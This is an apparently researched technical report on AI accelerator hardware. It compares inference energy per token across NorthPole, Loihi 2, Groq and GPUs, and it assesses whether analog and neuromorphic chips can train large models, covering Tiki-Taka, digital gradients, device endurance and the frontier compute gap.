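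Adding slower memory makes room for larger models, but it can severely reduce performance. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the equivalent problem on a GPU. They ran two models too large for the GPU's HBM, leaving 57% of one model's weights and 91% of the other's in the host processor's memory. Throughput was 4% to 22% of the trend for models that fit, and energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times the trend.

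### Energy per token on data-centre GPUs

Yang and Armour measured 86 open models on six kinds of hardware, reading power from the GPUs' own sensors. Most of their tests kept the GPUs as busy as possible, but they also ran seven configurations one request at a time on a server with eight H100s. Among these seven, the lowest energy use was 9.8 joules per token, for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion parameters per token, and the highest was 33 joules per token, for a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

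Serving one request at a time used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as serving many at once, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. This is because throughput was 11 times lower, while power was only 1.5 times lower.

Long answers reduce the benefit of batching. In runs of up to 128,000 output tokens, energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times higher in the last stretch than in the first 8,000 tokens. The growing caches had filled the memory, so the server could process fewer requests together.

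Long prompts can also raise the energy used per output token. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* compared batches of 16 with single requests when the model produced only ten tokens. Batching cut energy per token 6.3-fold with a 512-token context but only 1.17-fold with 4,000 tokens, probably because most of the energy went into reading the prompt. A 1-billion-parameter model tested on an H200, with 4,000 tokens of context and a batch of 16, used 7.46 joules per output token for ten-token answers and 0.72 joules for 512-token answers. A small model on a GPU can therefore appear to use more energy per token than a model eight times larger on NorthPole.

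In tests on four H100 GPUs, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used only 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion-parameter version. It also found a 25 to 40% difference in energy use between two optimised serving programs and a basic one.

The best GPU figures for models close in size to NorthPole's come from IBM. Appuswamy and colleagues ran their 3-billion-parameter model on four types of NVIDIA GPU with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. On one H100, energy use fell from 1.7 joules per token at a batch size of 1 to 0.21 at a batch size of 16. The lowest figure was 0.052 joules per token, at a batch size of 64 on an L4, a small 72-watt card for inference.

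IBM couldn't measure GPU power separately for each batch size, so it used one figure per card. For the H100 this was 700 watts, the card's limit, which is too high at batch 1. Yang and Armour's eight H100s drew only 30 to 57% of their combined limit when serving one request. If the same range applied here, NorthPole's advantage over the H100 at batch 1 would fall from the 73-fold that IBM reports to between 22- and 42-fold. (Eight GPUs sharing one request may spend more time waiting than a single GPU does, so the true figure could be higher.)

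These measurements also show that fetching weights accounts for only part of the energy a GPU uses at batch 1. At the A100's 105 picojoules per byte, fetching the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 0.16 joules. Even at 30% of its power limit, the H100 used over three times that much. It took 2.46 milliseconds per token, about five times the minimum set by its memory bandwidth.

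### All the systems side by side

| Hardware | Model and precision | Batch and context | Time per token for each user | Energy per token | What the energy covers | Developers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | 370 million; three-valued weights, 16-bit activations | 1; any length | 24 ms | 0.41 J | Chips, no output layer | Jetson Orin Nano, 16-bit |
| Loihi 2, sparse model | Same size, fewer active neurons | 1; any length | 4.5 ms | 0.075 J | Projection | Jetson Orin Nano, 16-bit |
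| NorthPole, 16 cards | 3 billion; 4-bit | 28; 2,048 tokens | 0.99 ms | 0.024 J | Cards only | Four NVIDIA GPUs, 4-bit weights |
| NorthPole, 84 cards | 8 billion; 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 28; 2,048 tokens | 2.8 ms | 1.05 J | Six whole servers | None |
| Groq, about 576 chips | 70 billion; precision not given | Not given | 3.3 ms | 1–3 J | Not given | H100 |
| H100 | 3 billion; 4-bit weights | 1; 2,048 tokens | 2.5 ms | 1.7 J | Card, at its power limit | – |
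| H100 | 3 billion; 4-bit weights | 16; 2,048 tokens | 4.8 ms | 0.21 J | Card, at its power limit | – |
| L4 | 3 billion; 4-bit weights | 64; 2,048 tokens | 46 ms | 0.052 J | Card, at a fixed 72 W | – |
| Eight H100s | 70 billion; 16-bit | 1; maths and coding tests | 10 ms | 33 J | GPU boards | – |

The 10 milliseconds in the last row comes from dividing the energy per token by the server's power of 3.2 kilowatts.

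### Latency, energy and batch size

The SRAM machines are faster for each user. On the 3-billion-parameter model, NorthPole ran each of 28 simultaneous requests 2.5 times as fast as an H100 running only one, which was the fastest GPU result. Groq's system is about three times as fast as eight H100s on a 70-billion-parameter model. The GPUs in these tests are from 2024 or earlier, and a Rubin GPU has nearly six times the H100's memory bandwidth, so the lead over current GPUs is probably smaller.

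The energy comparison depends on the model. On a 3-billion-parameter model, NorthPole uses less than half as much energy per token as the best GPU result, even though the GPU ran with a batch size of 64. With its host server included, NorthPole uses about 0.059 joules per token. Yang and Armour cite a Google measurement in which total serving energy was about 1.7 times that of the active accelerators. Applying that ratio to the L4 GPU gives 0.089 joules per token, which reduces NorthPole's advantage to a factor of 1.5.

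IBM published no GPU baseline for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the next table uses a rough estimate, which is the GPU times and energies for the 3-billion-parameter model multiplied by 8/3. In the last column, the GPU figures are also multiplied by Google's factor of 1.7. The accelerator figure for NorthPole is based on IBM's budget of 50 watts per card.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Time per token | Energy, accelerators only | Energy, whole system |
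|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 28 users | 2.8 ms | 0.44 J | 1.05 J |
| H100, batch 1 | 6.6 ms | 4.6 J | 7.8 J |
| H100, batch 16 | 13 ms | 0.56 J | 0.95 J |
| A100, batch 64 | 53 ms | 0.33 J | 0.57 J |

If the two H100 rows follow the earlier formula for batching, the H100 overtakes NorthPole at a batch of about 13 for the whole system, or about 29 for the accelerators alone. These rough estimates probably favour NorthPole, because energy grew more slowly than model size in *TokenPowerBench*, and because Google's factor includes idle machines and building cooling, which IBM's 10-kilowatt figure excludes.

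So an operator serving an 8-billion-parameter model to a few dozen simultaneous users could save energy by using GPUs if those users accept slower answers. If they need a token every 3 milliseconds, none of the GPU results in the table is fast enough.

Loihi 2's energy advantage would disappear sooner, because the Jetson uses only about 1.9 times as much energy per token at batch 1. The Jetson would roughly catch up if two requests could share each weight fetch with little extra energy. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the eight H100s use 33 joules per token. This would fall to 5 if batching helped by Yang and Armour's average factor of 6.6, and to about 4 with 8-bit weights as well. That is close to the 1 to 3 joules reported for Groq, though it is not known which parts of the system Groq's figure covers.

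Electricity may matter less than the price of the hardware. Yang and Armour compared four GPU systems at the same throughput and found that the hardware would cost about $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, while a year's electricity would cost $500 to $1,700. On that basis, needing 84 cards instead of one matters more than saving half a joule per token.

### A test that would settle it

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would be a good model for a direct comparison. IBM has worked out how to place it on 104 NorthPole cards, and Yang and Armour have run it on a GPU. Groq's system and current data-centre GPUs could run it too. Each team could choose its own number format, provided the model's test scores stayed the same.

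The test should cover batches of 1, 8, 64 and the largest size each system can run, with contexts of 2,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Existing benchmarks cover only part of this range. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) criticises one public leaderboard for fixing the batch size at 1, which doesn't reflect how real services work. It also points out that energy per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs for a task, so the test should report joules per completed request as well.

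Power should be measured at the wall socket, because energy comparisons can change with which components are counted. Yang and Armour compared the GB10, a small NVIDIA system that combines a processor and a GPU, with a workstation GPU. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy when they counted only its graphics circuits, but 1.03 times as much when they counted the whole chip package, including memory.

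The most informative result would be the lowest energy per request at each response-time limit. The SRAM machines would probably use the least energy at 3 milliseconds per token and 2,000 tokens of context, while GPUs running large batches would probably use the least at 50 milliseconds. It is hardest to predict which hardware would use the least for reasoning models, because their users want fast tokens but their answers can run to 32,000 tokens or more. With contexts that long, one copy of IBM's 8-billion-parameter system would have room for only one user.

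## Whether this hardware can train large models

Most results so far are for running models whose weights are already fixed. Training is harder for nearly all of this hardware because the weights change thousands or millions of times, and each change depends on small differences that analog circuits easily lose.

### What training adds to inference

A training step starts with the same forward pass as inference. Software then measures the error in the model's predictions, and a backward pass carries that error from the last layer to the first to determine how each layer's outputs should have differed. Combining each layer's error with its inputs gives a gradient. The gradient has one number per weight, which measures how the prediction error would change if that weight changed. An optimizer turns the gradients into weight changes, and the hardware writes the new weights.

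For each weight and token, the forward pass takes two operations, the backward pass two, and the weight gradient two more. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training also needs much more memory than inference. The usual optimizer for language models, AdamW, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. In a common setup, a weight and its gradient take up 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the two averages take 8. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, before counting the activations the system must keep for the backward pass. IBM's rack of 288 NorthPole cards runs three copies of such a model, but its 65 GB of on-chip memory would hold only half the training state of one.

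### Forward, backward and update on one array

Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, proposed training deep neural networks inside analog arrays and projected that this could be orders of magnitude faster. Both worked at IBM, which has also done much of the later research.

The backward pass is the easy part of training on this hardware. A layer that computes y = Wx in the forward pass has to compute z = Wᵀδ in the backward pass, where δ is the error at its outputs and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The chip only has to reverse the usual read, putting voltages on the columns and reading currents from the rows. *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* (2021) describes this as swapping the inputs and outputs of the circuits at the array's edges, so the weights stay where they are.

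The update is more difficult. For one example, the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes every weight according to

w_ij ← w_ij − η × x_i × δ_j,

where η is the learning rate, x_i is the input on row i and δ_j is the error on column j. The changes to a layer with N inputs and N outputs form a grid of N² numbers, but 2N numbers determine all of them. Mathematicians call such a grid a rank-one matrix.

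Gokmen and Haensch (2020), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, explain how an array can apply the weight update to all its cells at once. The chip sends random pulses along each row with a probability proportional to the input x_i, and along each column with a probability proportional to the error δ_j. A cell changes by one small step only when a row pulse and a column pulse arrive together. If the row pulses 50% of the time and the column 40%, the pulses coincide 20% of the time, so ten time slots produce two steps on average. The average change is therefore proportional to the product of x_i and δ_j, and the time the update takes doesn't depend on the size of the array.

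### Why unequal steps spoil the result

This works if a pulse upwards and a pulse downwards change a cell by the same amount. In most memory devices they don't. As the conductance rises, further upward steps get smaller and downward steps get larger. Gokmen and Haensch simulate a typical cell with

upward step = 0.001 × (1 − 1.66w) and downward step = 0.001 × (1 + 1.66w).

Upward and downward pulses change the weight by equal amounts at w = 0, the cell's symmetry point. At w = 0.3, an upward pulse adds 0.0005 and a downward pulse subtracts 0.0015. After 100 pulses in each direction, which should cancel, the weight has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.215.

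Training produces a great many such cancelling pulses. Near the best value of a weight, some examples push it up and others push it down, and the pushes balance. But this cell stays at 0.3 only if three-quarters of the pulses push it up. With balanced pulses it drifts towards zero, so the training optimum isn't a resting point. Gokmen and Haensch express this by adding a term to the update rule:

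w ← w − η × Δw × F(w) − η × |Δw| × G(w).

Here Δw is the gradient, F is half the sum of the two step sizes and G is half their difference, both relative to the expected step. F only changes the learning rate. The G term depends on the gradient's size but not its sign, so it always pulls the weight towards the symmetry point.

They simulated a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. The network got 2% of the test images wrong when trained with ordinary digital arithmetic, and about 15% wrong when trained with SGD on cells like the one above.

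### The Tiki-Taka correction

Gokmen and Haensch named their remedy Tiki-Taka because its two arrays keep passing information to each other. One array, A, collects the gradients, and the other, C, holds the slowly changing part of the weights. Periodically, the chip reads a column of A and adds a small multiple of it to C.

The asymmetry that harms an ordinary weight helps here. A cell in A settles at about 0.12 if 60% of the pulses push it up, and returns to zero if the pulses balance. A's values therefore give the gradient's direction correctly but understate its size, and C moves in that direction only while the gradient persists. In the same simulation, the error fell back to about 2%.

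A's zero has to match each cell's symmetry point, which differs from cell to cell. The chip can find this point by sending alternating pulses until the conductance stops changing, then store it in a reference cell. Phase-change memory is unsuitable for this because its conductance rises gradually, but a single pulse in the other direction resets it completely.

Storing the reference accurately turned out to be a serious problem. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, found that the second version of Tiki-Taka began to fail when reference values were off by about 5% of the weight range. Resistive RAM usually has programming errors of 5 to 10%. They proposed two fixes. One reverses the sign of the incoming gradients from time to time so that a fixed error in the reference cancels out, and it tolerates errors of about 25%. The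 other, called AGAD, calculates a fresh reference from recent readings and needs no reference cells.

However, AGAD uses about three bytes of digital memory per weight, although it accesses only one row at a time. An analog chip that trains this way therefore loses some of the density that makes analog memory attractive.

Other researchers try to improve the devices or correct the remaining errors. Stecconi, Bragaglia and colleagues built a resistive-RAM cell with more than 30 levels and a symmetry point within 5% of the centre of its range (*Analog Resistive Switching Devices for Training Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) estimates the symmetry point during training, and *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) adds further arrays to correct the first array's errors. The last of these was a simulation that ran on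 a single gaming GPU in one to three hours, which is roughly the scale at which this field usually works.

### Keeping the gradient digital

The alternative is to handle the gradient in ordinary digital circuits. In *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) used analog arrays for the forward and backward passes and added up the desired weight changes in digital memory. The chip sends a pulse only when the total for a weight reaches one step, the change that a single pulse makes. If a step is 0.002 and each desired change is 0.0007, the first two updates send no pulse. The third brings the total to 0.0021, so the cell gets one pulse and 0.0001 stays in memory. In their experiment, this cut device updates by a factor of more than 1,000.

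The main argument for this approach is that gradients depend on the small remainders left when larger contributions cancel. In *Making Analog Training Scale* (September 2026), Zhaoxian Wu and colleagues at Cornell, IBM and Sandia National Laboratories describe two training examples that contribute +10.0 and −9.9 to one weight's gradient. The correct sum is 0.1, but if each contribution can be off by 1%, the sum can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so the weight may move in the wrong direction. Between 8 and 16, the 8-bit floating-point format they tested can represent only whole numbers, so the contributions round to +10 and −10 and the update disappears.

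Wu and colleagues measure this effect by adding up the sizes of the contributions and dividing by the size of their sum. Here that gives 19.9 / 0.1, or 199. In a small transformer they found averages well above 1 in every type of layer, although a few weights with almost complete cancellation raise those averages. Rounding weights or activations to 8 bits did almost no damage to that kind of model, while rounding gradients ruined it. (DeepSeek and others do train large models partly with 8-bit numbers, but they rescale the values and keep the running sums at higher precision.)

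Digital gradients also allow modern optimizers. According to Nandakumar and colleagues, updating all cells in parallel restricts training to SGD without momentum, on one example at a time. Transformers usually need an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW.

But computing the gradient digitally is slow. Rasch and colleagues estimate that updating a 512-by-512 array takes 62 nanoseconds per example with AGAD and 3,025 with a digital gradient, if each array can use 175 billion digital operations per second. A forward or backward read takes about 40 nanoseconds, so a complete step of two reads and an update takes about 142 nanoseconds with AGAD and 3,105 with a digital gradient.

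If every array were kept busy, a system with a trillion weights would process 15 trillion tokens in 25 days with in-memory updates and in about a year and a half with digital updates. The 25-day run would be competitive with the largest GPU clusters. More digital circuits would shorten the longer run, but they would have to perform a third of all the operations in training, so even perfect analog arrays would cut the digital arithmetic in these layers only threefold.

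This may be the most important disagreement in the field, even though Gokmen and Fagbohungbe worked on both papers. Analog training is fast because it updates weights in memory, but nobody has shown that this method can train a large transformer. Computing gradients digitally has worked on larger models but loses much of that speed.

### How many writes training needs

Every pulse also wears the cell slightly. Rasch and colleagues counted pulses in simulations of a small image network. The busiest cell in the gradient array received 0.5 to 4 pulses per example, and the busiest cell in the weight array received 2 to 4 pulses per 10,000 examples.

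Applying these rates to a transformer gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Each token counts as one example because it gives a layer one input vector. Wu's largest run used 5,028 updates of 491,520 tokens, or 2.47 billion tokens. A much larger run might use 15 trillion tokens and a million updates.

| Cells | Pulses per cell, 2.47 billion tokens | Pulses per cell, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
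| Gradient array, in-memory updates | 1.2 to 10 billion | 7.5 to 60 trillion |
| Weight array, in-memory updates | 0.5 to 1 million | 3 to 6 billion |
| Weight array, digital gradients, one pulse per update | 5,028 | 1 million |

Published endurance limits for resistive RAM vary widely. *Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* (2025), a review, reports academic claims of up to 10^15 cycles for single devices but only about 10^6 for commercial memory, where a whole block has to work. *Multi-Level Neuromorphic Devices Built on Emerging Ferroic Materials* (2021) gives 10^6 to 10^8 for both resistive and phase-change memory. At the commercial figure, a chip could complete about one large training run with digital gradients before wearing out.

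That may be too pessimistic, since these limits describe switching a cell fully on and off, while training uses much smaller steps. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) found that four resistive devices still responded properly after 1.5 million low-voltage pulses. However, they reset the devices after every 5,000 pulses, and four devices can't show how a block of millions will behave.

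Gradient arrays need devices that can withstand far more writes. A capacitor is the obvious choice because each gradient only has to be stored briefly. *Device‐Algorithm Co‐Optimization for an On‐Chip Trainable Capacitor‐Based Synaptic Device with IGZO TFT* describes a capacitor cell that still worked after a billion pulses. The cell has six transistors, so it takes up far more space than a memristor.

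Stacked flash is, for now, the only analog memory dense enough for the largest models, and IBM and Micron's version could hold a trillion weights. But it is one of the least suitable memories for training them, because its cells tolerate few writes and the chip has to erase them a block at a time.

### The 123.6-million-parameter simulation

In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu and colleagues trained five transformers from scratch on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The models had 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A GPU program simulated the analog arrays, using measurements of lithium-based electrochemical RAM with about 1,000 levels per cell. The simulated arrays did the multiplications in the forward and backward passes, while digital arithmetic handled the gradients, AdamW, attention and normalisation.

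With the earlier mixed-precision method and SGD, the model learned nothing at this task. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, stayed at about 10.8, the same as if it gave all 50,257 possible tokens equal probability. Replacing SGD with an Adam optimizer barely helped.

The improvement came from two further changes. Wu and colleagues matched the converters' ranges to the signals, and they chose starting weights that fill much of the conductance range regardless of layer width. Wide layers normally have small weights, so without this choice the desired weight changes can be smaller than a cell's smallest step.

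| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, digital | Loss, simulated analog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 million | 137 million | 6.35 | 6.61 |
| 16.0 million | 320 million | 5.30 | 5.62 |
| 29.9 million | 599 million | 4.55 | 4.87 |

Across all five model sizes, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.231 with analog training and N^−0.238 with digital training, where N is the number of parameters. The similar exponents are the most encouraging result so far for analog training, because they mean that the errors did not become much more harmful as the models grew 18-fold.

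However, the analog models were worse at every size. At 29.9 million parameters, the analog loss was 7% higher. According to the fitted curves, an analog model would need about a third more parameters to reach the same loss. Since the training data grow with the model, that means about 1.8 times the compute, so analog hardware would have to be about 1.8 times as efficient to break even.

The fits are also fragile. Each model was trained only once with each method, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs. The curves include no minimum loss, although real text is never perfectly predictable, and five points can't show whether the gap would widen in a model 10,000 times larger. The 22 question-answering and language tests add little evidence, because models this small score at about chance on many of them.

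Wu and colleagues made several favorable assumptions about the simulated hardware. They gave it 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters, and didn't model the converters' energy, area or delay. In a much smaller model, cutting the output converters from 8 to 4 bits in both passes raised the loss from 2.33 to 3.53. When an output exceeded its converter's range, the simulated chip repeated the whole multiplication with smaller inputs, which would take extra time and energy. The simulation also allowed each array to be as large as its layer required. The output layer of the largest model has 768 inputs and 50,257 outputs, while the flash prototype's arrays sum 512 products at a time.

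Training results also depend on the type of memory. The same team trained a small eight-layer model on Shakespeare's plays with different simulated devices. The digital version reached a loss of 1.84, lithium electrochemical RAM 1.86 and capacitors 1.87. The four device models of resistive RAM ranged from 2.04 to 2.27, and phase-change memory did worst at 2.79. Electrochemical RAM, which had the lowest loss of the simulated devices, is also the least mature of these technologies and the furthest from production.

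Wu and colleagues claim to have shown that the training method can work, but say they haven't verified any advantage in efficiency.

### Training on physical arrays

Experiments on real devices are far smaller. Wu and colleagues listed analog training studies in which every learned matrix was on analog arrays. The largest physical experiment on their list, by Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM in 2018, had about 205,000 weights, one six-hundredth as many as the simulated transformer. At the small end, *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports training nine weights to imitate logic gates.

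| Physical experiment | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, electrochemical RAM (2021) | 9 | Truth tables of logic gates |
| Chen and colleagues, electrochemical RAM (2023) | 60 | Descriptions of mushrooms |
| Renaudineau and colleagues, resistive RAM (2026) | Up to about 4,000 | A few thousand pictures of bears |
| Nandakumar and colleagues, phase-change (2020) | 198,760 | 60,000 handwritten digits |
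| Ambrogio and colleagues, phase-change with capacitors (2018) | About 205,000 | 50,000 small photographs |

Even these experiments usually rely on a conventional computer for part of the work. Nandakumar and colleagues stored each weight in two real phase-change devices and changed it with pulses, but software read the conductances and did the multiplications. The network classified 97.73% of test digits correctly, within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary training. They estimate that the architecture would be 172 times as energy-efficient as a dedicated digital design, based on a system-level study of the same kind of small network. However, that study used 32-bit arithmetic for comparison, while GPUs train large models mostly at 16 bits or fewer.

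The 60-weight mushroom classifier comes from *Open-loop analog programmable electrochemical memory array* (2023), which shows why researchers like electrochemical RAM. A single pulse per cell turned one 10-by-10 pattern of conductances into another, with no need to check and correct the result. Software calculated the gradients in that case too.

Renaudineau and colleagues trained resistive-RAM arrays to distinguish four species of bear. A network already trained in software on a large collection of photographs reduced each picture to 32 numbers, and only the last one or two layers were trained on the arrays. With one layer, the chip did both the forward multiplications and the weight changes, and accuracy averaged 69.5%. With two layers, accuracy reached about 90%, but software emulated the multiplications from measured conductances to save time.

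These arrays kept their accuracy for at least a month after training. Their weight updates used 1/460 of the energy of the usual method, which checks and corrects every write. This approach is promising for adapting a sensor or medical device to its surroundings, but neither it nor the other hardware experiments come close to training a language model. In Renaudineau's review of earlier work, the only experiment with a backward pass in hardware used six devices to learn XOR, a logic function with four possible inputs.

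### Local learning rules

Backpropagation is awkward for brain-inspired hardware because each layer has to wait for an error signal from the layers after it, and has to remember its activations in the meantime. A local learning rule uses only information available at the connection itself. The best-known one is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If the sending neuron fires a time t before the receiving neuron, the connection gets stronger by

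A × e^(−t/τ),

where A sets the size of the change and τ how quickly the effect fades. If the sending neuron fires afterwards, the connection gets weaker. Connections that help to predict a spike therefore grow.

This suits a neuromorphic core, which already holds the weight and receives both spikes. Intel's Loihi chips can run rules of this kind, including versions in which a reward or error signal adjusts the weight change. Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland (2020) trained a network on the first Loihi to recognise ten odours from chemical sensor recordings. In the continual-learning experiment described earlier, Loihi 2 learned new objects from a few examples. In 2024, Alpha Renner and colleagues ran a form of backpropagation on Loihi itself to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits.

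Local learning rules can also reduce wear on the memory cells. *Unsupervised Learning on Resistive Memory Array Based Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes a rule that changed no connection more than 200 times while learning from 60,000 handwritten digits. The rule needs about 20 update operations per image, compared with an estimated 10,000 for standard spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP).

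Two of Renaudineau and colleagues' methods for recognising bears were also local, and were based on the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Each layer receives correct examples, such as a picture with the right label, and wrong ones, such as the same picture with a false label. It adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to correct examples and weakly to wrong ones, so no error has to travel backwards. This method reached 89.5%, a related one that needs only one pass per picture reached 89.6%, and backpropagation reached 90.0%. With five runs each, these differences could be due to chance.

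Matching backpropagation is much easier in a two-layer network than in a language model. In a deep network, an early layer has to learn features that are useful only because of what dozens of later layers do with them, and a local learning rule has no direct information about that. No local rule has yet produced a language model that competes with those trained by backpropagation.

### What trained the largest spiking models

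Developers therefore train spiking language models on GPUs. SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is among the largest, with versions of 7 and 76 billion parameters. Its developers continued training one of Alibaba's conventional Qwen models on about 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. This continued training took about 6 × 10^21 operations for the smaller version. SpikingBrain is good evidence that companies other than NVIDIA can supply training hardware, but it provides no evidence about training on neuromorphic chips. Researchers also used GPUs to train the 370-million-parameter model that later ran on Loihi 2.

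Digital processing-in-memory (PIM) has no comparable result either. Researchers have used UPMEM's modules to train simple statistical models such as linear regression and decision trees, but there seems to be no published case of a large language model trained on PIM. One would expect this from the design. SK Hynix's GDDR6-AiM, for example, performs one operation per byte it reads, while training can use each weight for thousands of tokens. At 512 billion operations per second, one die would take 41 days to do the arithmetic in Wu's largest run, while a Rubin GPU could do it in under eight minutes at its 16-bit peak.

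Groq's chips and NorthPole were built for inference. Cerebras comes closest to an exception among SRAM-based machines. Its processor is a whole wafer covered with small cores, each with its own SRAM. In 2023 the company trained a family of language models with up to 13 billion parameters on 16 of these wafers, and the largest took about 2 × 10^22 operations. The cores use ordinary digital arithmetic, and the weights stream in from external memory while the activations stay on the wafer. Cerebras therefore shows that training can work with a lot of memory close to the arithmetic, but not that it can work inside the memory cells.

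### The gap in training compute

Wu's largest run took about

6 × 123.6 million parameters × 2.47 billion tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. This is the largest well-known estimate for a real training run. Newer models may have used more, but AI companies rarely publish the figures.

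| Training run | What did the work | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nandakumar's digit classifier | Phase-change devices, with software | 2 × 10^12 | 230 trillion times as many |
| Wu's largest transformer | A simulation of analog arrays | 1.8 × 10^18 | 270 million times as many |
| SpikingBrain, 7 billion parameters | GPUs | 6 × 10^21 | 80,000 times as many |
| Cerebras's 13-billion-parameter model | Digital wafers with SRAM | 2 × 10^22 | 25,000 times as many |
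| Grok 4 | GPUs | 5 × 10^26 | – |

Frontier training exceeds a simulation by a factor of 270 million, or about 28 doublings. It exceeds the largest of these physical experiments by a factor nearly a million times greater.

Part of the gap comes from the time and money that large tests require, rather than from physics. Rasch and colleagues explain that simulating every pulse to every cell takes so long that large networks are impractical, and their largest test had 4.3 million parameters. A simulated run may therefore be small because simulation is slow, rather than because the method would fail at a larger size. Physical arrays would avoid this problem, but no laboratory has yet had a strong reason to manufacture millions of trainable cells before the training method is settled.

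Several results would show that the gap is closing:

| Milestone | Current position |
|---|---|
| A simulated transformer with at least a billion parameters, several runs, 8-bit converters and arrays of realistic size, with no growth in the loss gap | 123.6 million parameters, one run, 16- and 9-bit converters, arrays of any size |
| Forward pass, backward pass and weight updates on one chip for a network with a million weights | Most experiments leave some of these steps to software |
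| A whole array, not single devices, that survives a billion training pulses | One capacitor cell has done so |
| A transformer with 100 million parameters trained on physical arrays to the loss that simulations predict | About 205,000 weights, in an image classifier |
| Less total energy than a current GPU system to reach the same loss, with converters and digital gradients included | No measurement |
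| A local learning rule that trains a 100-million-parameter language model about as well as backpropagation | Small classifiers |

The energy measurement would matter most to buyers, but the second milestone is probably the best early sign. A chip that completes the whole loop by itself would make larger experiments much cheaper and reveal faults that simulations and computer-controlled arrays can't show.

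## How soon it could matter and what it would change in AI forecasts

Nobody has yet trained a large model on analog or neuromorphic chips, so this hardware would probably first affect AI by making inference faster or less expensive. Even for inference, once a prototype works, someone still has to manufacture the chips in volume, write the software and persuade operators to install them.

### From a laboratory device to a data centre

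Chip factories are reluctant to add new materials because a mistake can spoil other products on the same line. Start-ups therefore prefer memory cells that factories already know how to make. EnCharge computes with capacitors that standard factories can build, according to *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026). Mythic says that manufacturers have shipped 150 billion units of the type of memory cell it uses. TetraMem's resistive RAM is less established, but TSMC has made it on a 22 nm process, and TetraMem says the memory adds little complexity to manufacturing (Evertiq, *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone*, 2026).

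The next problem is yield, the share of chips that work. Memory makers build in spare cells to replace faulty ones, and designers who combine memory with arithmetic have to do the same. d-Matrix's next chip, Raptor, has 840 memory banks per die, including 72 spares. Analog arrays are harder to test because a working cell can still hold its conductance too poorly to be useful.

Raptor also shows why packaging and supply matter. It bonds a TSMC processor die on top of a custom DRAM die, which has to work at up to 105°C. At that temperature the DRAM loses data so quickly that it needs refreshing eight times as often as usual. Tom's Hardware's *d-Matrix stacks AI accelerator directly on custom DRAM* (2026) reports that only three companies make leading-edge DRAM in volume, and that their HBM4 lines are nearly sold out through 2026. d-Matrix hasn't named its supplier or given a firm launch date,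 although its chief executive said in June that Raptor would launch in 2027.

Next, a compiler has to translate an ordinary model into instructions for the chip, and an analog chip can't run the whole model. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem. Mythic has partnered with Videantis, a designer of digital processors, for the other 5%. The two companies discuss a potential 100-fold efficiency gain over GPUs. But if the other work takes 5% of the energy, the gain would be only 20-fold even if analog multiplication used none. Videantis would have to cut the energy used by the other work at least fivefold to make a 100-fold gain possible.

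Finally, customers need the chips to work alongside the GPUs in their data centres. d-Matrix bought a software company, Wallaroo, because customers had said that performance wasn't the only barrier and that running mixed hardware was too complicated (d-Matrix, 2026).

### Closures, delays and one volume product

Peddie counts more than 100 private companies developing AI processors, with $28 billion invested (*AI processor start-ups, the money continues to flow in*). Only a few use neuromorphic or in-memory computing.

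| Company | Technology | Funding | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain AI | Neuromorphic and in-memory | $25 million Series A; a planned $150 million round collapsed | Almost all staff gone |
| Untether AI | Digital logic beside SRAM | $152 million | Closed in June 2025 |
| Mythic | Analog flash | $165 million, later another $125 million | Developing a new generation |
| EnCharge | Analog capacitors | Over $144 million | Early access only |
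| TetraMem | Analog resistive RAM | – | One chip validated, a second sent to the factory |
| d-Matrix | Digital compute-in-SRAM | $275 million in its 2025 round | Shipping to priority customers |
| Unconventional AI | Analog circuits inspired by the brain | $475 million | Test chips |

(A dash means no figure.)

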